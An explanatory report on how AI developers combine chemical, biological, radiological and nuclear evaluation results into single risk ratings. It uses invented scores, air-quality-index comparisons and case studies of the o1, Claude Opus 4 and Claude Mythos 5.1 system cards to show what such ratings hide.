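# Single CBRN risk ratings and domain-specific findings in frontier AI disclosures

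## What is a CBRN risk rating, and what does it summarise?

A CBRN risk rating is a judgment, published by the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, of how far the model could help someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other leading AI companies publish these ratings when they release new models. The rating is usually a named level, or a statement that the model does or does not cross a threshold the company set beforehand. Each of the four kinds of weapon is called a domain. A single rating that covers more than one domain is an aggregated rating, while a test result or expert judgment about only one domain is a domain-specific finding.

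### System cards and safety frameworks

Readers normally find the rating in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, tests and safeguards. Some companies call it a model card or model report. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, such as filtering requests, checking who may have access, and protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. System cards are long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two versions of its Claude model, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, runs to more than 200 pages, with about sixteen on chemical and biological evaluations. Developers also revise the cards after release. For example, OpenAI added material to its GPT-6 Astra card twice in late September 2026.

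A developer rates CBRN risk against its safety framework, a separate published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. The framework centres on thresholds, the levels of capability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), one threshold covers all four CBRN domains. A model reaches it if, in a set of reference scenarios, it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift to add to the expected harm "at severe scale".

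Uplift means how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task, compared with the tools that person already has. It therefore depends on which tools are used as the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compiled its members' thresholds for biological threats as of May 2025 in its *Issue Brief* (2025), and the companies used different baselines. OpenAI measured against the tools available in 2021, Anthropic against the online resources of 2023, and Amazon against other publicly available research and tools. A fixed year stops the standard from becoming laxer as everyone's tools improve, but over time the baseline becomes a less accurate measure of what an attacker could do without the model. All the thresholds required the uplift to be "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum conceded that developers must use their own judgment about what those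 words mean.

The Forum presents capability thresholds as a compromise between two other limits companies could have set: one on the computing power used in training, and one on the estimated probability of harm. Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor guide to danger. A limit on the probability of harm would address the danger directly, but nobody can yet estimate that probability reliably.

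### How a developer reaches a rating

Developers begin by writing threat scenarios with outside specialists. Each scenario describes who the attacker is, what they are trying to do and how this might lead to severe harm. The specialists also identify bottlenecks, the steps at which such an attacker would probably fail. Developers then test the model for signs that it removes those bottlenecks.

The evidence comes in several forms. Benchmarks are the quickest to run, because they are fixed lists of questions with known answers that a computer can mark. They measure what a model knows better than they measure what a person could do with its help. On a virology benchmark that includes images, Anthropic reports a score of 0.58 for Mythos 5.1, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. Agent tasks test more than knowledge, because the model has to complete a long piece of work in many steps,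 often using software tools. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two such tasks in virology, where Anthropic regards any score over 0.80 as notable.

In expert red teaming, specialists act as attackers, use the model and rate its help. Anthropic uses a scale from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could offer. Its biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median rating of 2. Two of the chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. It is hard to say what the chemistry result is because the ratings vary so widely among so few people.

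A human uplift trial is the most direct test of how much a model helps. People without specialist training attempt a safe imitation of part of the scenario, some with the model and some without, and the difference in success between the two groups is the uplift. Such trials are slow and expensive, so developers also run looser exercises. In one, Anthropic paired biologists with experts in using language models and asked them to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of general microbiologists. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but this is their own estimate, not a comparison with a group working without it.

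Not every model goes through all of this. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes a much shorter process for models less capable than the most advanced ones. If a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than an older one that its developer already considers safe to release, that comparison may be enough. So two companies can both report that a model is below a threshold when one has run an elaborate simulation with human volunteers and the other has compared test scores.

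A CBRN risk rating is best read as an expert opinion supported by measurements. The Forum advises developers to weigh all the evidence together, because a single test will rarely settle the question, and it admits that the field does not yet know which combination of evidence is enough. Google sets "alert thresholds" to give warning before a model reaches the actual risk threshold. If a model reaches the actual threshold, an internal "governance function" must accept the remaining risk before outsiders get access. Anthropic says it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the lower of its two chemical and biological thresholds, and it treats its recent models as though they had. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the higher threshold. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, agreed with that conclusion but objected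 that it relied heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of them on chemical weapons.

### The four domains

Chemical weapons harm people with a toxic substance, such as chlorine gas or the nerve agent sarin. Biological weapons use bacteria, viruses or other disease-causing agents, or the toxins that living things produce. A German official definition in CIPedia, an online glossary, assigns nuclear fuel and the effects of nuclear chain reactions to the nuclear domain, and all other radioactive material to the radiological domain. The usual example of a radiological weapon is the dirty bomb, which Domestic Preparedness, a trade publication, describes as an ordinary explosive with radioactive material added. A dirty bomb contaminates an area but, unlike a nuclear weapon, does not get its explosive force from the radioactive material.

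An AI model supplies information and advice, so it helps an attacker most where lack of knowledge is the main obstacle, and this varies between domains. A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, which only large industrial plants can produce and which states guard closely, so advice alone is not enough. A dirty bomb requires far less expertise, and the main hurdle is obtaining a strong radioactive source without setting off radiation detectors. Many toxic industrial chemicals are already in commercial use, but nerve agents are harder to acquire. Mauroni (2010), in *Homeland Insecurity*, a critique of American policy on CBRN terrorism, notes that the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had millions of dollars, its own facilities, trained chemists and years of practice behind its sarin. In biology, the starting material can multiply, much of the equipment is common in legitimate laboratories, and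 skill matters a great deal, so a knowledgeable assistant could make more of a difference. Even there, the Forum cautions, information alone may not overcome an attacker's need for a laboratory and dangerous materials. Attackers are also harder to detect in biology, for the developer as well as the police. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that sophisticated actors can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

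Past attacks are spread just as unevenly across the four domains. *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks*, a survey of past incidents, attributes 31 attacks, or 8.0% of the total, to biological agents and 12, or 3.1%, to radiation. Since no terrorist group has detonated a nuclear weapon, chemicals must account for nearly all the rest. However, the frequency of past attacks is a weak guide to the worst case, which safety frameworks are meant to address.

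### Where the grouping came from

The four CBRN domains are very different, and the reasons they share a label have little to do with how the weapons are made. In 1948 the United Nations Commission for Conventional Armaments defined "weapons of mass destruction" as atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapons of comparable effect. According to *Farewell to WMD* (Enemark, 2011), the commission wanted to limit its own mandate by separating these weapons from conventional ones. For about the next four decades, the phrase almost always meant nuclear weapons alone.

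Armed forces needed a term for the hazards they equipped their troops against. They used ABC (atomic, biological, chemical) in the 1940s and 1950s, and later NBC. In the 1990s they began to use CBRN, which added radiological weapons because of growing concern about dirty bombs. The grouping makes sense for this purpose because a soldier or firefighter who enters a contaminated area needs a mask, a protective suit and a way to decontaminate afterwards, whatever the contaminant turns out to be.

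The term then moved into civilian emergency planning. Mauroni writes that the US Department of Homeland Security essentially copied the military's defence concept when it began to prepare for CBRN terrorism in 2003. Mauroni complains that officials lost sight of the difference between NBC weapons, which states develop with top scientists, dedicated facilities and large budgets, and the cruder CBRN hazards within reach of a terrorist group. Mauroni calls for a more consistent policy across the four domains but does not object to treating them together.

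AI policy adopted the existing acronym CBRN but uses it for a different purpose. *The New CBRN Paradigm*, published by HDIAC, a US military information centre, describes a report from the Department of Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction on the misuse of AI to develop or produce CBRN threats. Several AI companies first set thresholds for CBRN weapons as a group, though some now rate only chemical and biological (CB) weapons. Emergency planners group the domains because responses to attacks have common elements. AI developers have to judge whether a model makes an attack easier to prepare, and preparation differs much more between domains.

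### What one published level can merge

Most obviously, a single level can hide the domain, but it can also hide the kind of attacker. Anthropic separates its two chemical and biological thresholds by attacker. The lower, CB-1, concerns people with basic technical training who want to produce a known weapon; the higher, CB-2, concerns a well-resourced team that wants a novel one and would otherwise have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. Other companies have put different attackers at the same level. Under Microsoft's May 2025 wording, a model reached the "High" level if it gave meaningful help either to an expert working on a novel CBRN threat or to someone with a general science education working on a known one. A reader who saw only "High" could not tell whether the danger came from a handful of experts or from a much larger number of people.

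The level may also describe the model either before or after its safeguards. Google distinguishes inherent risk, which a model would pose without protective measures, from residual risk, which remains with them. Developers usually test for inherent risk. Anthropic ran much of its red teaming on a version of Mythos 5.1 without the training to refuse harmful requests, since refusals would have lowered the scores. The two risks can differ greatly in practice. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. At launch, the earlier Fable 5 blocked almost all questions about biology.

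A model with a dangerous capability can still accurately be rated low risk. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the CB-1 threshold, yet judges the resulting catastrophic risk low, "but still not negligible", because of the safeguards. A model below a threshold can still be dangerous without safeguards. Anthropic judged the earlier Mythos 5 to be below CB-2, but said this judgment was much less clear than for previous models and that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

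Suppose a system card describes a model only as "below the CBRN threshold". A reader can consult the developer's safety framework to find out which attackers and what scale of harm the company had in mind. The reader can also infer that the company did not conclude, for any of the four domains, that the model gave those attackers enough help to cross the threshold. But the rating does not show whether the company tested all four domains, or how close the model came to the threshold in the domain where it was most capable.

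## What information is lost when several domain results become one rating?

How much information a single rating loses depends on how the developer combined the domain results. Safety frameworks describe these methods in words, but simple formulas make it easier to see what each one discards.

Suppose a developer could score a model in each domain as a fraction of the threshold, although real evaluations do not produce such simple numbers. A score of 0 would mean no uplift, and 1 would mean that the model had just reached the threshold. The chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scores are c, b, r and n.

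### Ways of combining the results

- Highest domain: the rating is max(c, b, r, n), the largest of the four scores.
- Any domain over the threshold: the rating is "above" if at least one of c, b, r and n is 1 or more, and "below" otherwise.
- Average: the rating is (c + b + r + n) / 4. A weighted average multiplies each score by a weight first, and the weights add up to 1.
- Overall judgment: experts look at all the evidence and choose a level. There is no formula.

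The any-domain rule is met when the highest score reaches 1. Google's single CBRN threshold is most naturally read as an any-domain rule, since enough uplift in one domain would reach it.

One advantage of an overall judgment over the formulas is that experts can consider how the parts interact. Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *Meaningful, useful and legitimate information in the use of index numbers*, give an example from air pollution: sulphur dioxide does more harm when there are also particles in the air, and an index that simply adds the two misses this. Chemical and biological knowledge may combine in a similar way, for instance in work on toxins. The drawback is that readers cannot reconstruct the judgment, because even with all four domain results they would not know how much weight the experts gave to each.

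### Three invented models

The scores in this table are invented.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear | Highest | Any domain over? | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | No | 0.325 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | No | 0.325 |
| C | 0.05 | 1.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.10 | Yes | 0.3125 |

Models A and B call for different precautions because A's developer should worry first about chemistry and B's about biology. All three formulas still give them the same result, as would any formula that treats the domains alike, because the two models have the same four scores in a different order. Weighting the domains would separate A from B, but it would give other models with different scores the same result. If biology counted three times as much as chemistry, a chemical score of 0.90 would add as much to the total as a biological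 score of 0.30.

Model C has crossed the biological threshold, which the highest-domain and any-domain rules both show but the average does not. C's mean is lower than A's, although A has crossed no threshold, because C's very low chemical score offsets its high biological one. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's research centre, calls this compensation. It warns that composite figures may "disguise serious failings in some dimensions" if their construction is not transparent. Compensation makes no sense here, because a model's weakness in chemistry does not reduce the risk from its help with biology. It can be reasonable in an economic index, where strength in one sector may offset weakness in another.

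The handbook suggests a geometric mean for cases where high scores should only partly offset low ones. For four scores, this is the fourth root of their product. It works when high scores are good, because a single very low score pulls the result down sharply. On a scale of danger, this means a very low score in one domain can mask a high score in another. The geometric mean is about 0.16 for A and 0.11 for C, so C, which crossed a threshold, looks about a third less dangerous than A, which did not. With the ordinary mean, the difference was only 4%.

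Researchers who study pollution indices have names for such failures, in a literature that Roberts and colleagues trace to Ott in 1978. "Eclipsing" occurs when an index reports highly polluted air as less polluted, giving people a false sense of security. "Ambiguity" is the opposite error, a false alarm. *Describing Water Quality with Aggregate Index* (2000) defines ambiguity more narrowly, as a case where every component is acceptable but the overall index is not.

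The mean eclipses model C, hiding that it is over the threshold in at least one domain. Adding the scores would instead create ambiguity, or a false alarm. A's total is 1.30, so a developer who set the limit for the total at 1 would declare A too dangerous even though it is below the threshold in every domain. Pindex, a pollution index introduced in the San Francisco Bay Area in the 1960s, had this flaw. It added each pollutant's percentage of a harmful level, so five pollutants at 20% counted the same as one at 100%.

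The OECD handbook still accepts the use of summary figures. It acknowledges that people find one number easier to interpret than many, and reports that opponents of combining indicators object mainly that the weights are arbitrary. It recommends building composites that readers can break down into their parts.

### Distance, trend and untested domains

The any-domain rule doesn't show how close a model is to the threshold. Model A, whose highest score is 0.90, and a model that scored 0.05 in every domain would both be rated "below". The highest-domain rule shows the distance for only the highest-scoring domain, so a model that scored 0.90 in all four domains would get the same rating as Model A.

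Named levels such as "medium" and "high" fall somewhere in between, because each level covers a range of scores. The handbook cautions that categories discard a great deal of information about variation. In its example, an index that labels every country more than 20% above the mean "above average" gives the same label to a country 25% above and one 300% above. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists a similar problem, "range compression", among 24 faults of risk matrices, which are grids that assign a risk level to each combination of likelihood and impact. Krisper would replace these grids with fully quantitative methods, but that is hardly an option for CBRN risk without reliable probabilities of harm.

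Risk matrices can also put risks in the wrong order. The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains the risk analyst Cox's finding that ranking by matrix can be worse than ranking at random if the likelier risks tend to be the less harmful ones. The CBRN domains plausibly fit this pattern, since chemical attacks are the most common and a nuclear attack could be far more destructive. A developer who used a matrix to decide which domain deserved most attention could therefore make a serious mistake. Cox's finding matters less for a developer who only asks whether each domain has crossed its threshold, because that doesn't require ranking them.

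A rating can also move in the wrong direction over time. Suppose A's developer removes some chemistry from the training data of the next model, which then scores 0.60, 0.85, 0.05 and 0.05. The highest score has fallen from 0.90 to 0.85, although the biological score has almost tripled. Someone who compared only the two ratings would conclude that the danger had eased slightly. The any-domain rule would give both models the same rating. The mean would rise from 0.325 to 0.3875, but it would not show that biology was the reason.

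Suppose instead that A's developer never ran any radiological or nuclear tests. The highest score is still 0.90, and readers can't tell from the rating whether those domains were tested and scored low or were never tested. An average depends on how the developer handles the missing scores. Leaving the two domains out gives A a mean of 0.60, while entering them as zero gives 0.30, but neither number contains any evidence about those domains.

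Most statistical methods for estimating missing values assume that the gaps are random. The OECD handbook notes that there is often no basis for judging whether they are. In AI testing, the gaps are probably not random. A developer may skip a domain because it expects a low score, which might be a sound reason, or because it lacks the specialists to run the tests, which would not be evidence about the model.

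Untested domains matter much more when the overall rating is "below the threshold" than when it is "above". A developer can justify "above" with one domain over the threshold, whatever the other three would have shown, but needs evidence or a good argument for all four to justify "below".

### Combining uncertain results

The scores so far have been exact, but developers are often unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. In another invented example, experts estimate a 30% chance that a model has crossed the threshold for chemical weapons, 20% for biological, 2% for radiological and 1% for nuclear. What is the chance that it has crossed at least one?

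If the four are independent, the chance that it has crossed none is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 54%, so the chance that it has crossed at least one is about 46%.

They may well not be independent. The combined chance can never be lower than that of the likeliest domain, 30%. It would be exactly 30% if the model could cross the other thresholds only when it had also crossed the chemical one. Nor can it be higher than the four chances added together, 53%, which it would reach if no two crossings could happen together. In general, for chances p₁ to p₄:

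max(p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄) ≤ chance of at least one crossing ≤ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ (or 1, if the sum is larger)

For AI models, the lower part of the range seems more likely. Much of what makes a model good at chemistry, such as careful reasoning and broad knowledge of scientific papers, also makes it good at biology. Testing errors are probably correlated across domains too, since a team that fails to draw out a model's full ability in one domain may do the same in another. If crossings tend to coincide, the combined chance is between 30% and 46%.

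The combined figure shows the overall chance that at least one threshold has been crossed, which a reader could easily miss in the separate figures. In each domain, "not crossed" is much more likely than "crossed", so a developer could justifiably write "probably below the threshold" four times. But the chance that all four statements are true is only about 54% if the domains are independent, and it could be as low as 47% if they are not. A developer who accepts a 30% chance of error in each domain may therefore be accepting a much larger chance of error overall.

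Readers cannot recover the domain results from the combined figure. A combined chance of 46% could mean that one domain was at 46% and the rest at zero, or that four independent domains were at about 14% each. The first case calls for more testing in one domain, and the second calls for it in all four. A yes-or-no rating would also hide the uncertainty, and Krisper lists neglecting uncertainty as a fault of risk matrices.

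### How the Air Quality Index names the cause

The US Air Quality Index follows the highest-domain rule, but it keeps one piece of information that an unexplained CBRN rating loses. It exists because American cities once summarized air quality in too many different ways. *Air Quality Index Reporting* (1999), a rule from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes a 1970s study of 55 urban areas in the United States and Canada that published an air quality index. They used 14 different indices with different warnings, which in effect made 55 systems. The EPA introduced a uniform index in 1976.

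The current rule is in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. It covers ozone, two sizes of particles, carbon monoxide, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide. Agencies first convert the concentration of each pollutant into a sub-index on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 500. The rule has a table of breakpoints, which are concentrations matched to index values, and agencies draw a straight line between them:

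sub-index = I_low + (I_high − I_low) × (C − C_low) / (C_high − C_low)

Here C is the measured concentration, C_low and C_high are the breakpoints on either side of it, and I_low and I_high are the matching index values. For example, 210 micrograms of the larger particles per cubic metre falls between breakpoints of 155 and 254, which match index values of 101 and 150, so the sub-index is 101 + 49 × 55 / 99, or about 128.

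The highest sub-index becomes the Air Quality Index for the day. In the rule's example, the highest is ozone, at 206. The shortest acceptable report gives that number along with the category and cause, "Very Unhealthy, due to ozone". Agencies must always name the main pollutant. When the index is above 100, they must also say which groups are especially sensitive to that pollutant.

The same air quality index value calls for different people to take care, depending on which pollutant caused it. Some commenters on the EPA's 1999 rule wanted to rename one category "unhealthy for children and other sensitive groups". The agency refused because the wording would be wrong for some pollutants. Children are a sensitive group for ozone, but for carbon monoxide the people most at risk are those with heart disease. Similarly, if a CBRN rating names no domain, outsiders cannot tell whether chemists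 or biologists should examine the model next.

The index still loses a lot of information. Agencies may publish the values for the other pollutants but do not have to. Roberts and colleagues compare a day when five pollutants all score 100 with a day when one scores 100 and the others 10. The index is 100 on both days, though the air is clearly better on the second. They also imagine one policy that would leave one pollutant at 301 and four at 25, and another that would leave all five at 300. The index ranks the first as worse, "Hazardous" rather than "Very Unhealthy", because of a one-point difference that could be a measurement error.

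The rule also allows an agency to leave a pollutant out of the calculation if its sub-index has stayed below 50 for a season or a year. A pollutant can therefore be missing because the agency measured it and found it low. When a CBRN rating doesn't mention a domain, readers can't assume that the developer assessed that domain and found low risk.

### The missing common scale

The comparison with air quality fails because the scales differ. The EPA could compare pollutants because it had health evidence for each. It generally set 100 at the pollutant's national short-term health standard and 500 at a concentration that presents an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to the public. Values of 150 for ozone and for carbon monoxide therefore indicate roughly similar levels of concern.

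The choice of scale can change the conclusion. Roberts and colleagues describe early studies that added up pollutants by mass, which made carbon monoxide more than half of all air pollution. When researchers weighted each pollutant by how harmful it was, carbon monoxide's share fell to just over 2%.

AI developers have no agreed scale of this kind for the four CBRN domains. Their thresholds use loosely defined words and threat scenarios that differ between domains. Nobody has shown that being 90% of the way to a chemical threshold is equivalent to being 90% of the way to a biological one, or even what "90% of the way" would mean. The fractions in the invented examples assume that such comparisons are possible. Naming a weapons domain, unlike naming ozone, might also help someone do harm by showing an attacker where a model is most useful.

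Many of the results are also ordinal, meaning they rank things without measuring the gaps between them. Anthropic's 0-to-4 scale for expert red teaming is probably ordinal. Roberts and colleagues point out that comparing averages on an ordinal scale is meaningless, because the answer depends on arbitrary labels. Suppose one model gets 4, 1, 1 and 1 in the four domains and another gets 2 in each. The second has the higher mean, 2 against 1.75. If the developer had labelled the top level 8 instead of 4, the levels would keep the same order, but the first model would have the higher mean, 2.75 against 2.

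Comparing the highest scores avoids this problem as long as all four domains share one scale. If each domain has its own, a developer could change which domain comes out highest by stretching the chemical scale and leaving the biological one alone. The any-domain rule would still give the same result, because stretching a scale moves the score and its threshold together. So the formula that discards the most information also requires the fewest assumptions. This supports publishing a simple yes or no, but it equally supports publishing four separate answers, one for each domain, since they do not need a common scale either.

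## Which domain lay behind the ratings developers have published?

Developers often publish enough detail for a reader to work out which domain produced an aggregated rating, but the detail may come many pages after the rating itself. In OpenAI's card for o1 and Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the case for each rating is mainly about biology. The companies disclosed much less about chemical weapons. On radiological and nuclear weapons, OpenAI published a full set of expert ratings for o1, while Anthropic published no results for Opus 4.

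### OpenAI's o1

In December 2024 OpenAI rated its reasoning model o1 "Medium" for CBRN. At the time, the company used four levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical) and released a model only if it rated Medium or below with safeguards in place. The single rating covers two sections of OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), one on chemical and biological threats and one on radiological and nuclear threats, which report different results.

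OpenAI rated o1 Medium for chemical and biological threats because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. The company considered the risk limited because such experts already know a great deal. It did not expect o1 to enable non-experts, who would lack the necessary laboratory skills. Readers can learn from this short summary that the rating is about biological threats and attackers who are already experts.

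Nine of the ten tests in that section concern biology alone. In one, 46 biology experts compared human experts' answers with answers from a version of o1 that lacked the final safety training, and they preferred the model's for accuracy 75% of the time. The model did worse at practical work. It scored below the median human expert at finding errors in laboratory protocols and could not reliably carry out a lab assistant's routine computer tasks.

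In the tenth test, biosecurity and chemistry specialists from Signature Science, which works on national security, assessed whether o1 could help create new chemical or biological threats. They rated 22 of 34 scenarios Medium and 12 Low, but OpenAI did not say how many of the 34 were chemical. It also ran some chemistry question sets but left the scores out of the card. So even in a section with "chemical" in its title, OpenAI gives a biological reason for the rating and no separate result for chemistry. Pairing biology with chemistry matters more now because OpenAI has since made "Biological and Chemical" a separate category.

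For radiological and nuclear weapons, OpenAI recruited nine experts, who held 42 conversations with a version of o1 that had not been trained to refuse requests. They first rated four High, but other experts reviewed those four and lowered the ratings, leaving 32 conversations rated Low and 10 Medium. The finished model refused all the Medium and High prompts, and OpenAI rated it Low.

OpenAI rated one half of CBRN Medium and the other Low, and the overall rating was Medium, as it would be under the highest-domain rule. A reader who saw only "Medium" for CBRN could reasonably have thought that OpenAI was as worried about dirty bombs as about disease.

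The Low rating describes the model with its safeguards. Without them, about a quarter of the conversations were Medium. For CBRN as a whole, OpenAI gave o1 the same level with and without safeguards, "to err on the side of caution". If OpenAI had been equally cautious about the radiological and nuclear half, that half might have been rated Medium too.

OpenAI also used no classified information, so it could not assess some steps in weapons development. It wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would require the involvement of the US Department of Energy. "Low" therefore means low on tests a company could run with unclassified material, a limit the overall rating does not show.

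### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards, which it called AI Safety Level 3, because it could not rule out that the model had reached its CBRN-3 threshold. A model reached that threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. The threshold covered all four domains, but the test results Anthropic published covered only biology.

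The most direct evidence came from a human uplift trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only basic internet resources averaged 25%, while those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. In its threat analysis, Anthropic had set the acceptable limit at 2.8 times and the point of significant additional risk at 5 times. The uplift from Opus 4 was below the acceptable limit, but so close to it that Anthropic would not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Every participant made critical errors, including those who used the model.

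Other biological results were just as mixed. The model scored 0.83 on one of two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign of having reached the threshold, and 0.72 on the other. It beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, fewer than the 27 Anthropic had set as its level of concern.

Anthropic openly states in the card that it ran no chemical, radiological or nuclear tests of its own. It gave priority to biology over chemical testing, and for chemical risks it drew on analysis by the British and American governments' AI institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration evaluated its models for radiological and nuclear risks, but Anthropic does not publish the results. These disclosures fill only two short passages, but they are among the most useful in the card for an outsider because they show what the public evidence does not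 cover.

Anthropic later wrote that biological weapons had been "a major initial focus" of its evaluations and safeguards because of the potential consequences. The Opus 4 decision is therefore best understood as a near-threshold result for biology. Findings from the government partners may also have influenced the decision, but the reasons Anthropic gave were biological. The published results are not enough to determine whether the model was close to the threshold or well below it for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

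The labels made the focus on biology easy to miss. In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic titled a table of six tests "CBRN evaluations", though all six were biological. A few months later, the table of contents in its *Claude 4.1 System Card* listed only biological results under the same heading.

Outsiders then repeated the label, in one case giving the same entry to two companies that had tested different sets of domains. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) tabulates the dangerous-capability tests that each developer had reported by July 2025. In the row for biological and chemical risks, the institute gave Opus 4 a "Yes ('CBRN')" and listed ten evaluations, all biological. It gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the same entry, but the expert assessments it recorded for that model covered biological, radiological and nuclear risks and did not mention chemical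 ones.

### Claude Mythos 5.1

By September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, the company's thresholds covered only chemical and biological weapons, and its main judgments still combined the two. Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, but not CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons.

Most of the evidence for both judgments concerns biology:

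| Evidence | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| Expert red teaming (uplift, 0 to 4) | Two experts: comparable to a knowledgeable expert; one expert: 0 | Median of 2 |
| Tabletop exercise | None | Plans against an engineered crop disease |
| Long virology tasks | None | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | None | 0.58 |
| DNA screening test | None | Met all criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens |
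| RNA prediction and design | None | Above the 75th percentile of human participants |
| Virus shell prediction | None | Better than a simple use of a specialised protein model |

The last five rows are the full set of automated tests. Anthropic accurately labels them "Biological risk results" in its heading and lists each as relevant to known or novel biological weapons, so a reader can put together most of this table in a few minutes.

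The RNA and virus shell tests are the only automated evidence on novel weapons. Anthropic ran both with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. In the RNA test, a model studies measurements of some sequences, predicts the values for others and then designs new sequences that should score highly. Dyno had given this task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Mythos 5.1 passed their 75th percentile on design and their 90th on prediction, and Anthropic concluded that it matches the top performers. In the virus shell test, a model predicts whether altered versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will assemble properly. Anthropic calls both tests early indicators, which measure skills that are necessary but not sufficient for designing dangerous biological agents.

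The newest automated test for CB-2 that *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* identifies is the RNA task, introduced in May 2026. It has no counterpart in chemistry. About 200 pages in, among the model's general abilities, the card reports that Mythos 5.1 leads on Anthropic's organic chemistry benchmark, but Anthropic does not use this result in its risk judgment. Skill at ordinary organic chemistry does not prove that a model can help make weapons, but it is a good reason to test whether it can.

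The shortage of chemical evidence hardly matters for CB-1, because a model can cross that threshold in one domain alone, and Anthropic cites the virology results to support its view that Mythos 5.1 may have done so. The shortage does matter for CB-2, because a rating of "below" the threshold has to hold for chemistry too.

Anthropic argues that the model is below CB-2 because of four weaknesses. The model rarely has new ideas, goes along with a user's poor plan until the user challenges it, sometimes misreports what published studies found, and gives technical estimates with too much confidence. These weaknesses would probably hinder a chemist as much as a biologist. But Anthropic writes that they limit the model's value for developing novel biological weapons, and concludes from this that the model is below the combined threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

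The card contains some direct evidence for the chemical half of that conclusion, though it consists of the opinions of three experts. No expert in either domain rated Mythos 5.1 at 4, the level of a world-leading specialist, and a model would need roughly that level of skill to reach CB-2.

Anthropic also merges the two panels when it describes the model's mistakes. Reviewers found errors of a factor of ten or more, and figures for yields and doses that turned out to be guesses, but readers cannot tell whether the chemists or the biologists found them. In a new exercise, Anthropic's own science fellows tried to design a novel or enhanced agent capable of mass harm. Graders rated the resulting plans only "marginally feasible", and Anthropic does not say whether the agents were chemical or biological.

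The extra safeguards, by contrast, are specific to biology. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the same expanded limits on dual-use biology research that it had introduced for Mythos 5. These limits fit the evidence it published. If a later model came closest to CB-2 in chemistry, limits on biology research would do little to reduce that risk.

### What three chemists can show

The three chemistry ratings from Anthropic's red-teaming were apparently 3, 3 and 0. Anthropic plots the red-team ratings in a figure, with one dot for each expert's rating of a scenario. Of the chemistry ratings, the accompanying text gives only the 0 as a number. It describes the other two as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, which matches the rubric's wording for a 3, "comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist".

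The three chemists' ratings have a median of 3, one level above the median for biology. Their mean is 2, so comparing chemistry's mean with biology's median would show no difference. If one of the two chemists who found the model helpful had agreed with the third, the chemistry median would have dropped from 3 to 0.

A short calculation shows how little three ratings reveal about what chemical weapons experts in general would think. Suppose that Anthropic had picked its experts at random from a large pool. The range from the lowest rating to the highest would miss the pool's median only if every expert fell on the same side of it. Each expert has at most a one-in-two chance of falling above the median, and the same for below, so for n experts:

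chance that the range includes the median ≥ 1 − 2 × (1/2)ⁿ

The range of three experts' ratings has a 75% chance of including the typical expert's view. Here that range runs from 0 to 3, which already covers four of the scale's five levels. With six experts the chance would rise to about 97%, although they could still disagree just as widely. Anthropic presumably chose its experts for their knowledge and availability rather than at random, so the real uncertainty is larger.

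The ratings are still useful. Two specialists in chemical defence apparently found the model about as helpful as a knowledgeable colleague, and a third person's bad experience does not refute that. A catastrophic-risk threshold concerns what a capable attacker could get from a model, so the highest ratings deserve more weight than the typical one.

The third expert may have disagreed so strongly because they chose a harder scenario or knew more about the subject than the other two. The cause may also have been how they used the model, since Anthropic says that getting the most scientific help out of a model is "challenging and error-prone" even for experienced researchers. The model itself could also be responsible, because the red teamers generally worked with an earlier version without safety training, which still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks and may have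 done the same in chemistry. Asking each chemist to repeat the others' scenarios would be a simple way to find out.

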